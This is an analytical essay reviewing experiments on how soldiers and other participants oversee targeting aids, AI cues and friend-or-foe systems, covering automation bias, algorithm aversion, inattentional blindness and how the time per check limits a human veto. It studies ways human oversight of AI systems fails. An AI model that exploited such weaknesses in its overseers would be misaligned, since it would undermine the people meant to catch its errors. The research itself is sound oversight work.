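If an army tracked operators' eyes to check that they looked at the whole scene, it would still fail to detect some errors, because people who miss a target can be just as likely to look at it as people who notice it. Flinders University's *Fire-power for the mind in warfare* describes a research project on these errors. The link between looking and noticing varies with the task. In one experiment reported in *An Investigation of Inattentional Blindness* (2023), where the researchers changed the contrast of the objects, looking at the unexpected object was closely linked to reporting it.

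People can also notice things they never look at directly. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, soldiers reported 98% of the civilians in windows that they glanced at and 72% of those they did not. Eye movements are therefore an imperfect guide to what an operator noticed or missed.

Looking at less of an image does not always make people less accurate. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked the eyes of 12 experienced radiologists as they read mammograms with and without an AI system that scored suspicious areas. HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* reports that, with the AI, they looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area, down from 11.1%, and spent more time on the part containing the lesion. They also got better overall at telling cancers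 from healthy scans, improving from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There was no evidence that they missed more cancers.

AI marks also don't always narrow the search. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study in which only false marks changed how radiologists looked at mammograms. They spent less time looking at the falsely marked areas than they did without the AI, but were still good at rejecting the false marks.

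Mammography suits this kind of help because the AI is looking for the same thing as the radiologist. Surgery is a closer comparison with targeting, because what matters may be something the software wasn't designed to find. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, describes one such experiment, in which image guidance made 40 participants faster and more precise, but only 14 of them noticed a stray surgical clip, compared with nine of the ten who worked without it.

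One guided group saw its images on a separate screen, and only four of its ten members noticed the clip, so the problem doesn't seem to depend on graphics covering the scene. However, the groups were tiny, and the original paper did not explain how the researchers decided whether someone had noticed.

### The civilian beside the marked vehicle

A cue often leaves out the facts that would justify refusing a strike. A box around a launcher doesn't show that a family is sheltering behind the next wall. The dispute over the 2019 raid near Barisha is about who was in the vehicle, and a box around the vehicle could not show that.

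None of the military experiments asked people to refuse a strike because of something outside the cue. Yeh and colleagues tested whether people overlooked a more important target, and Nicoll tested whether they overlooked another threat. The Army experiment included civilians, but the soldiers just had to report them by pressing a button. We can therefore only infer that a cue on a vehicle makes an operator more likely to overlook the civilian beside it.

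The inference is plausible because the mechanism doesn't depend on which object is overlooked. A person who stops searching early can miss a child as easily as a nuclear device. But an operator whose procedure requires a check for civilians expects that there may be some, and people following a cue are least likely to miss what they expect. An analyst with recorded video can also look again, which the scouts at Illinois could not do once they had reported a target. The danger is probably greatest when the operator has only seconds to decide, or when nobody told them to look for the thing that would be a reason to refuse. If the software shows only the cued object, paying closer attention to the screen won't help.

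Narrowing could also make operators worse at recognising ordinary false alarms when the evidence against a cue lies around the cued object. That would lower their d′ on cued objects and therefore their best catch rate, as lookalike lorries did in the earlier example. These experiments did not measure how large any drop would be.

The usual way of scoring vetoes doesn't account for bystanders. A cue on a real launcher is correct even if a family is standing beside the launcher, so a test that scores only the cue would count a refusal to strike as a wrongful veto. Suppose 20 of the machine's 180 correct cues mark targets that nobody should strike because of who is nearby. An operator who noticed all 20 and refused could have a wrongful veto rate up to 11 percentage points higher than one who saw only the box.

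## How do friend-or-foe aids change the decision to shoot?

A box around a vehicle cannot show which side its occupants are on. Armies have tried to determine this with combat identification aids, which send the target a coded query and wait for a reply. Most of these aids contain no AI, but researchers have tested them with soldiers firing live rounds. The shooter's decision is also close to a veto, because the shooter can refuse to fire even when the aid's output seems to favour firing.

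Interest in these aids grew after the 1991 Gulf War. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, attributed 24% of American combat deaths in that war to friendly fire. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reported in *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* that about 61% of the friendly-fire incidents were ground-to-ground mistakes.

### Why "unknown" does not mean "enemy"

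*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes a system for American combat vehicles. When the gunner uses the laser rangefinder, the system sends an encrypted query to the targeted vehicle. A friendly vehicle with the right transponder sends back an encrypted reply, and a "friend" light comes on in the gunner's sight. If no reply comes, a voice message reports the target as unknown. The exchange takes less than a second. A version for infantry put the laser on the rifle and the transponder on the helmet.

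A reply is good evidence that the target is friendly, unless the enemy has learned to fake it. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of what the target is, because it could be an enemy, a civilian, an ally whose army never bought the device, or a friend with a flat battery or a broken antenna. The aid cannot identify an enemy, so a shooter who treats "unknown" as "enemy" is using missing information as a reason to fire.

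How often that shooter would be right depends mostly on who else is nearby. If the enemy cannot fake replies, then

share of "unknown" targets that are enemies = enemies ÷ [enemies + civilians + friends × (1 − reply rate)]

Suppose a patrol meets 20 enemy fighters, 40 friendly soldiers and 40 civilians, and 90% of the friends' transponders reply. The aid shows "unknown" for the other four friends and for all the enemies and civilians, so only 31% of the "unknown" targets are enemies. Perfect transponders would raise this only to 33%. Without the civilians, it would be 83%, even with the imperfect transponders. A soldier who learned to use the aid on a range with no civilians could therefore learn to shoot at "unknown" targets, and would usually be right until they patrolled a town with many civilians.

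### Twelve soldiers on a live-fire range

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, tested a simulated aid of this kind on an outdoor range in Maryland. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each run had ten threats in tiger-stripe camouflage and five friends in the standard army pattern. A target stayed up for three or four seconds, or until a bullet hit it. The soldiers had orders to shoot all threats on sight and minimise shots at friends and non-combatants, although no target represented a civilian. To query a target, they pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" in a headset.

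The soldiers did some runs with no aid, some with an aid that identified all five friends, and some with an aid that identified only three of the five. They knew which aid they had. The last aid is called "60% reliable" because it identified 60% of the friends. It also responded "unknown" to all 10 threats, so 10 of its 12 "unknown" responses in each run (83%) were for real threats. The soldiers also wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the darkest pair brought the light close to that at dusk.

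The table adds up the friends that the soldiers fired at, out of 60 in each cell.

| Light through the goggles | No aid | 60% aid | 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |
| All, of 180 | 83 | 38 | 0 |

The aid's reliability made a large difference to how often soldiers shot at friends, but no significant difference to how often they failed to engage threats. They failed to engage 48 of 360 threats with no aid, 45 with the 60% aid and 32 with the 100% aid. Kogler could not tell whether they chose not to shoot those threats or ran out of time.

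The 60% aid cut the shots at friends by more than half, but it probably didn't protect friends whose transponders failed. Across all runs with this aid, it showed "unknown" for 72 friends. The counts don't show which friends the soldiers fired at, but no soldier fired at more than two in a run, as we would expect if they spared every friend whose transponder replied. If so, all 38 friends they shot at were among the 72, and the soldiers held their fire on 47% of the friends shown as "unknown", compared with 54% of all friends when they had no aid.

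If we treat "unknown" as a cue to fire, a friend marked "unknown" is a false alarm, and holding fire on that friend is a successful veto. The next table compares the soldiers' catch rates with the best possible ones. For the last column, we use the criterion model with equal stakes and assume that the soldiers could tell threats from friends marked "unknown" as well as they told threats from friends when they had no aid. Their d′ is then about 1.7, 1.3 and 0.6 for the three sets of goggles.

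| Light through the goggles | Held fire on friends, no aid | Held fire on friends that gave "unknown" | Best rate after "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| 10% | 63% | 50% | 30% |
| 2% | 32% | 29% | 1% |

Kogler interprets the results with the darkest goggles as misuse, meaning that soldiers relied too much on the aid. This is doubtful, because soldiers who could barely see fired at about two-thirds of the friends even without the aid (first column). Judged by the last column, they gave "unknown" too little weight, like the participants in the dot experiments who did not shift their criterion far enough.

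But few armies would accept that shooting a comrade is no worse than letting a threat go. If it is ten times worse, the best catch rate is about 90% with all three sets of goggles, and the soldiers' rates were far lower. They would also have been much too quick to shoot even without the aid, and that would be their main fault. The order to shoot threats on sight may have encouraged it. The numbers are small, and a single target changes the middle column by four percentage points.

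The aid did not slow the soldiers down, which surprised Kogler. With it, they took 1.9 seconds on average to query a target and fired their first shot at a threat after 3.3 seconds, versus 3.4 seconds without it. Kogler concluded that the aid made the decision itself faster. This may have a drawback, since one way to decide faster is to spend less time looking at the camouflage.

### Knowing how far to trust the aid

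Kogler's experiment followed up a laboratory study by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001), *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*. In that study, 91 students looked at pictures of military terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The aids were right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time overall, though Kogler's summary gives the top figure as 100%. Students followed wrong advice more often than they rejected correct advice, even with the least accurate aid.

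That comparison doesn't prove over-trust by itself, because even an ideal veto-holder approves wrong cues more often than they refuse right ones when the machine's cues are right 60% of the time. More worryingly, Kogler reports that the students did not seem especially sensitive to how reliable their aid was. An ideal user would have followed the best aid much more readily than the worst.

People may misjudge an aid's reliability when they have to work it out for themselves. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, gave 24 participants a simulated rifle-mounted aid whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how far each person's response criterion moved when the aid was available. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their criterion more closely to it.

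In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) displayed the aid's reliability so that shooters did not have to remember it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both its reliability and the target's identity than when the two appeared separately.

Kogler's soldiers also knew how reliable their aid was, but it is less clear that they used this information. After each run, they estimated how much they had relied on their own vision and how much on the aid. On average, they gave vision 31% of the weight with the 100% reliable aid and 41% with the 60% reliable aid, a difference that could be due to chance. So they said they relied mainly on the aid even when they knew it would fail to identify two friends in five. That was reasonable on this range, where five in six "unknown" targets were threats, but they could not have known this from the stated reliability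 of 60%. A soldier needs to know what share of "unknown" targets are enemies, which can't be calculated from figures for the transponders alone.

Bryant and Smith compared two aids in a computer game in which 24 people guarded a checkpoint. One was a light on the rifle that shone blue for a friend and stayed off for "not-a-friend". That label overstates what a real transponder can show, because a missing reply doesn't prove that someone isn't a friend. The other aid was a hand-held display of friendly soldiers' positions, known as blue-force tracking. Both aids led people to shoot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends. But people with the position display leaned toward shooting, while people with the light leaned toward holding fire.

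In a second experiment, with 24 people, Bryant and Smith delayed the position display by ten seconds. People shot significantly more friends, whether or not they knew about the delay, and showed a strong bias toward shooting. Those who knew may have found the delay hard to correct for, because they still didn't know where anyone was now. A friend who had moved in the last ten seconds would be standing where the display showed no one. Here too, people seem to have taken missing data as a reason to fire. Bryant and Smith reported that tracking systems in use at the time typically lagged by several minutes.

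Unreliable signs can make people more or less willing to shoot, depending on which side's signs are unreliable. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) used a similar game in which friends or enemies sometimes had features that did not fit the usual pattern. People became considerably more reluctant to shoot when the friends were inconsistent, and slightly more willing when the enemies were. Their ability to tell friends from enemies (their sensitivity) did not change in either case. The share of enemies they shot varied across conditions, but the share of friends did not vary measurably. Making soldiers doubt their information may therefore lead them to shoot fewer enemies without protecting many friends.

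### A threat estimate for near and far targets

Gardony and colleagues tested something closer to an AI cue, a running estimate of how likely an approaching soldier was to be an enemy. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part in virtual reality, and the researchers analysed data from 29 after excluding those who felt unwell, became drowsy or performed very poorly. On each trial, a figure walked toward the participant from 50 or 75 metres away, and the participant had to judge from its camouflage whether it was friendly or enemy. The camouflage was either one side's pattern or a blend of both.

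In two of the three blocks of trials, a threat estimate appeared above the box around the figure, as either a bar that filled up or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer. Participants earned points, and on each trial there was a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. They answered in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in an earlier version without these pressures.

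Neither form of the estimate clearly reduced errors overall, but the estimate may have changed which errors the soldiers made. The table shows the results for figures with pure camouflage, where the right answer was visible to anyone close enough. The differences are separate statistical estimates, so they don't always match the gap between the two columns before them.

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong | Difference in points (95% interval) |
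|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Box only | 10% | 34% | −23 (−38 to −6) |
| 50 m | Box and bar | 10% | 27% | −14 (−32 to −1) |
| 50 m | Box and dots | 5% | 28% | −23 (−36 to −10) |
| 75 m | Box only | 18% | 38% | −19 (−36 to +1) |
| 75 m | Box and bar | 39% | 39% | 0 (−18 to +20) |
| 75 m | Box and dots | 33% | 37% | −4 (−21 to +15) |

With near figures, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy", and were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to training to avoid friendly fire. Seeing a threat estimate did not change it. With far figures, soldiers stayed cautious when they saw only the box, but not when they also saw an estimate. The share of "enemy" answers that were wrong then roughly doubled, from 18% to between 33% and 39%, while "friendly" answers became no more accurate. If soldiers had fired whenever they answered "enemy", a larger share of their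 shots would have hit friends.

But the evidence for this is weak. The interval for far figures with only a box just includes zero, so the soldiers may not have been very cautious to begin with. The intervals for the two estimates are also wide enough to include a caution of 18 to 21 points, about as large as the caution that supposedly disappeared.

The published table also seems to contain two misprints. The interval printed for the 39% for wrong "enemy" answers with the bar is 1% to 22%, which excludes that figure. The 39% is probably right, because it agrees with the reported difference of zero. The table prints the last difference as +4, although 33% is less than 37%, so the sign is corrected above.

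### Relying on the aid when it is hard to see

If the effect is real, the soldiers followed the estimate most when it was least accurate. The estimate improved as the figure approached, but it seems to have influenced them when the figure was far away. Kogler's soldiers described a similar shift. They said vision accounted for 53% of their decision with the clearest goggles, 38% with the middle ones and 18% with the darkest.

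Under the criterion model, it makes sense to rely more on a machine when you can't see well, provided the machine still works. A transponder doesn't need daylight, so Kogler's soldiers had good reason to trust a "friend" reply more at dusk, although Bryant and Smith note that dust and humidity can disrupt the signal. Darkness, haze and distance do affect software that recognises targets in ordinary video, because they degrade its images as well as the operator's view.

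If dusk lowers the operator's d′ from 1.5 to 0.6 while the machine still gives 180 correct cues and 80 false alarms, an operator who decides optimally at equal stakes will catch 15% of the false alarms instead of 58%. If dusk also makes half of the machine's cues wrong, the operator should stop favouring the machine's answer. The operator will then catch 62% of the false alarms but also refuse 38% of the correct cues. An operator who still trusts the machine's daytime record will catch only 15% of the false alarms.

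## Do soldiers follow wrong AI targeting advice?

A soldier has more reason to fire when an AI identifies a target as an enemy than when a transponder query goes unanswered. Researchers disagree about what soldiers do when the AI is wrong. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that cognitive bias and speed can distort human oversight of targeting software. But Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that legal scholars often assume automation bias without evidence. He thinks they overlook algorithm aversion, which can make people reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

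Automation bias means following advice that is wrong, while algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that is right, or at least better than one's own judgment. Both sides could be right about the same operator, who might approve half of the wrong cues and refuse half of the right ones. Several of the experiments in this dispute mix the two.

Whether people trust AI too much or too little may depend on how much they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who each identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change most of their answers after receiving advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least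 background in AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

The curve has the predicted shape, but Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The curve therefore shows how readily people changed their answers, not how often the AI misled them.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

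Participants judged each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. After most answers, they received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was described as either extensively tested or still in training. They could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described.

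Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer on right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated share of wrong advice followed | 8.3% | 18.2% |

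The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could make the second row's error in them. The last row comes from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice, so its percentages are about twice as high. By that measure, cadets followed roughly one wrong recommendation in 12, and the public more than one in six.

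Even 8.3% probably understates how often cadets switched answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them, because cadets whose first answer was already wrong agreed with the wrong advice and had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time. If they were equally accurate in the easier rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times, and they switched in 20 of those cases, or 10%.

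Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so the third row seems to count a cadet who was right from the start and stayed right as having rejected the advice. That makes the row weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than they suggest. No other reading fits the numbers. The advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and 229 rejections would be 89% of those. Cadets who were right in 77% of practice rounds can hardly have started with the wrong answer that often.

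On the same assumption about accuracy, about 199 of the 229 "rejections" came from cadets who already agreed with the AI. The other 30 came from cadets who rejected correct advice that contradicted their own answers, while 29 cadets in the same position accepted it. Cadets who disagreed with the AI would then have changed their answers about half the time when it was right and a tenth of the time when it was wrong, which would make them fairly good at telling good advice from bad. By Kahn and colleagues' measure, a person who ignored every recommendation would score about 50% for aversion and zero for automation bias.

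This reconstruction is rough. Applying it to the public, who were right in only 52% of practice rounds, implies that they followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. That is hard to believe, so practice scores may be a poor guide to how people did later.

The difference between the cadets and the public is better established than the reason for it. It remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. They suggest military education may be responsible but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also American volunteers surveyed in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, although it is central to Horowitz and Kahn's theory.

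The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but in this experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other.

### Israeli personnel approving strikes

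*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) studies a setting much closer to a real veto. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, more than eight times as many people as in the West Point study. According to the project's University of Haifa web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target in a simulated scenario.

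Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky calls this strong evidence of algorithm aversion in the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. The gap shrank when participants received more detail about the intelligence. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

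The result counts against the idea that military personnel approve recommendations simply because they come from a computer, but it does not show how many of an AI's errors they would catch. Suppose 80 of 260 proposed strikes are wrong, and officers approve 200 when the proposals come from human analysts and 180 when they come from an AI. The 20 extra refusals could all stop wrongful strikes. But if the officers can't tell which proposals are wrong, about six of them will stop a wrongful strike and 14 will block a strike on a real target.

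Comparing two sources of advice also reveals little about how much people defer to either. An officer who approved 90% of an AI's wrong recommendations would still appear averse to the AI if they approved 95% of wrong recommendations from humans.

The preference for human intelligence may not have been a mistake. If officers have good reason to think that human analysts are more accurate than the software, they should approve more of the analysts' proposals. The difference in approvals doesn't show whether the analysts actually have a lower error rate.

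Lower trust in the AI's accuracy could also explain the larger gap at high collateral damage, without any special fear of machines. Suppose an officer has no independent evidence and believes that human analysts are right 95% of the time and the AI 85%. If wrongful strikes and wrongful refusals are equally bad, the officer should approve proposals from both, because each is more likely right than wrong. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad, the officer should approve only proposals that are at least 91% likely to be right, which means approving the analysts' and refusing the AI's. The officer trusts the AI equally in both cases, but trusting it less than the analysts changes the decision only when the stakes are high.

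People don't always prefer human sources. The West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI and for the human analyst. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers most often for a human analyst described as extensively tested. When the adviser was still in training, though, they changed them more often for the AI than for the human.

### Labels that made no detectable difference

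Trainee officers in Australia neither followed AI labels nor visibly reacted against them. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner who was protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away with a remote-controlled weapon and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

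The trainees watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long. In each clip, a stranger appeared, and the trainee could click to shoot or let the clip run to the end. In one series, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a gun or a phone. A third of the clips had correct on-screen labels imitating those of a commercial vision AI, a third had incorrect labels, and a third had none. When the labels made no difference to the first 54 trainees, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27.

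| Footage | Right decisions, correct labels | Right decisions, no labels | Right decisions, incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The paper attributes these percentages to the series with the rifle and camera, but they average to the overall accuracy for both series. None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, but with so few trainees, the margin of error on the difference between correct and incorrect labels is about eight percentage points for the clear footage and 12 for the blurred. The labels could have had a moderate effect in either direction that the researchers could not detect.

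The trainees made many serious errors that had nothing to do with the labels. In the researchers' model, when the stranger wore military clothing and the labels were incorrect, trainees made the right decision 94% of the time if the stranger had a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the stranger had a camera. So they shot about two-thirds of the people with cameras, and about four-fifths in the blurred footage. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape explains the errors. Correct labels in those clips did not help the trainees detectably more than incorrect ones.

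Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that, in the clear footage, trainees were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. These figures conflict with the results for the camera. They make sense if 96% is instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 69% is the share of decisions to shoot that were right. On that reading, the trainees shot about four in ten of the unarmed people in the clear footage and just over half in the blurred footage, so their main fault was shooting too readily.

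In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest two reasons the trainees ignored the labels. The briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, and people may trust what they see for themselves over information from an unfamiliar tool. Trainees had plenty of time to look, and some complained that the clips were too slow. Most felt they had made the right decision even when they had not.

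Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. This resembles the best-known finding about algorithm aversion, that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make errors (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). But only half of the labels on the clips were correct, so distrusting them was reasonable. We can't tell from this experiment whether the trainees would have lost trust as readily in software that was right 95% of the time.

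### People who changed their minds about killing

The most alarming results come from two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online. None took part as soldiers.

Participants played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol. A robot then gave an opinion that agreed or disagreed with theirs at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

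| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The figures for disagreement include cases where the robot was right as well as cases where it was wrong, because its advice was random. If we assume that participants' first answers in the first experiment were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, they must have followed about 53% of the wrong advice that contradicted them and 72% of the right advice. They had some ability to tell when the robot was wrong, but not much.

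The same calculation doesn't work for the second experiment. For accuracy to fall to 41%, participants would have had to change right answers more often than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite. One of the published figures may be wrong, or may describe a different set of rounds.

Holbrook and colleagues call this behavior overtrust, and it was, given the robot's real accuracy. But participants had no way to know that the robot was guessing, because they never learned whether an answer was right. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time should usually change their answer when the two disagree.

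The robot's frequent disagreement was a possible clue, as Holbrook and colleagues note, but a weak one. If the robot had been right 80% of the time and its errors had been independent of the participant's, it would have disagreed in about four or five of the 12 rounds, compared with about six in the experiment.

People changed their identification almost as often when they disagreed with a machine that only displayed text (65% of disagreements) as when they disagreed with a talking humanoid robot (68%). So people could also be swayed by a label on a targeting screen, at least when they are similarly unsure.

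Participants changed their minds less often when that meant killing someone they had first identified as a civilian than when it meant sparing someone they had first identified as an enemy. For someone with a veto over strikes, the dangerous advice is to treat civilians as enemies. The overall 58% rate therefore probably overstates how often participants accepted such advice and understates how often they accepted advice to spare an enemy.

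### Why did the cadets resist and the drone players give way?

Civilians in the aircraft study followed only about 18% of wrong advice, which is evidence against the idea that soldiers resist bad advice and civilians accept it. Even if half of that advice agreed with their first answer, giving them no reason to change, they would have changed their answer in only about 36% of the remaining cases, well below the 53% in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment.

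The tasks differed in how much people could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare visible features with a guide. The drone players had to remember a symbol shown for less than a second, and looking at the image again didn't help. In the first drone experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it.

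This fits the earlier finding that Kogler's soldiers relied more on their friend-or-foe aid as the light got worse. It also suggests that the same operator might resist wrong advice about a tank in clear video but accept wrong advice about which of two blurred figures had carried a rifle a minute earlier. The difference in tasks is the most plausible explanation, but it has not been tested directly. No experiment gave both tasks to the same people, and the studies also differed in advisers, instructions and scoring.

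### Answering first is different from vetoing a cue

At West Point and in the drone game, people gave their own answer before they received advice, so researchers could see when the advice changed someone's mind. But an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box and the vehicle together, and may never form an opinion independent of the software.

The cadets had to answer first, so they had already looked at the wings and tail when the AI named the wrong side. An operator who sees the cue at the start may look mainly at the marked object, or look for features that confirm the label. The cadets' low error rate might therefore have been higher if the cue had been on the screen from the start. But the evidence that order matters is mixed. In the baggage-screening experiments, showing the aid's answer before or after the X-ray image did not noticeably change how efficiently people used it.

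Doing nothing also has a different effect under an override veto. Cadets who kept their original answer rejected the AI's contrary advice, so those who were just stubborn or in a hurry resisted automation bias by default. With a veto, the same stubbornness or haste would let every error through.

In the Australian experiment, the labels were on the screen while trainees were deciding, which is closer to an operator's situation. But the labels only named objects. The weapon fired only when the trainee clicked, and no commander or computer had proposed a strike for the trainee to refuse. The Israeli experiments come closest to an approval veto because they asked people to approve strikes, but the reported difference in approvals can't be converted into a catch rate.

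The West Point average of 8.3% also combines false alarms, in which the AI called a friendly aircraft hostile, with misses, which a veto cannot correct. If the cadets were more cautious about one kind of error than the other, as the drone players were, the average does not describe how they would respond to false alarms.

### Nobody learned how often the AI was wrong

The advice was right about half the time in the aircraft rounds, the labelled Australian clips and the drone game. Each decision had only two possible answers, so the advice was no better than a coin toss, and ignoring it was the best response. The experiments show how people respond to useless advice that they may believe is good, which is an important danger, but they cannot show how well people would supervise software that is usually right.

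Researchers include so much wrong advice because, if the advice were right 90% of the time, a person making ten decisions would see only one error on average. But how operators respond to a machine that errs half the time may not predict well how they would respond to a more reliable one, since the laboratory experiments described earlier found that people use aids differently as reliability changes.

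Participants also had too little experience to learn the error rate. A typical cadet received AI advice in only four or five rounds, divided between an AI described as extensively tested and one described as still in training. Cadets got feedback on their own answers during practice, before any advice appeared. The drone players got no feedback. The Australian trainees could spot some errors on the screen, but saw only eight labelled clips each. The published summaries of the Israeli experiments describe no period in which personnel learned how often the system was right.

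These studies therefore measure how much people trust an unfamiliar machine, based on a description or a first mistake. They are weak evidence of how much an operator would trust it after seeing 5,000 cues and learning the outcome of some. The laboratory studies that gave people feedback or a long learning period used coloured dots and scratched smartphone screens, and did not test soldiers deciding whether to shoot.

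In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-and-control simulation. They then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

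The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice. After three months, the robot was about as persuasive as the human, and many cadets followed its advice in both directions. But the choice was a moral one with no agreed right answer, so their changes of mind can't be counted as errors. The cadets also had no record from those three months of how often the robot's moral advice had been wrong.

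## What happens to the veto in military operations?

In military operations, a veto also depends on how long the person has to use it and on whether the strike goes ahead when that time runs out.

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared approval and override vetoes. Twelve people supervised up to four simulated drones in a search for targets. In some runs the software waited for their consent, and in others it acted unless they stopped it. Performance was clearly better with consent than with override or manual control. The evidence is thin because only one of the two groups received wrong recommendations, and those made up just 5% of the total.

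### From cues per hour to seconds per check

The rate at which cues arrive sets the average time available for each one:

seconds per check = 3,600 × number of reviewers ÷ cues per hour

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 after looking at a cue for one minute. If they gather independent evidence at a steady rate, their d′ grows with the square root of viewing time. The table applies this to the machine with 180 correct cues and 80 false alarms, assuming equal stakes.

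| Cues per hour for one reviewer | Time per check | d′ | Best catch rate | Wrongful veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes | 3.0 | 89% | 4% |
| 60 | 1 minute | 1.5 | 58% | 10% |
| 240 | 15 seconds | 0.75 | 24% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 0.37 | 2% | 1% |

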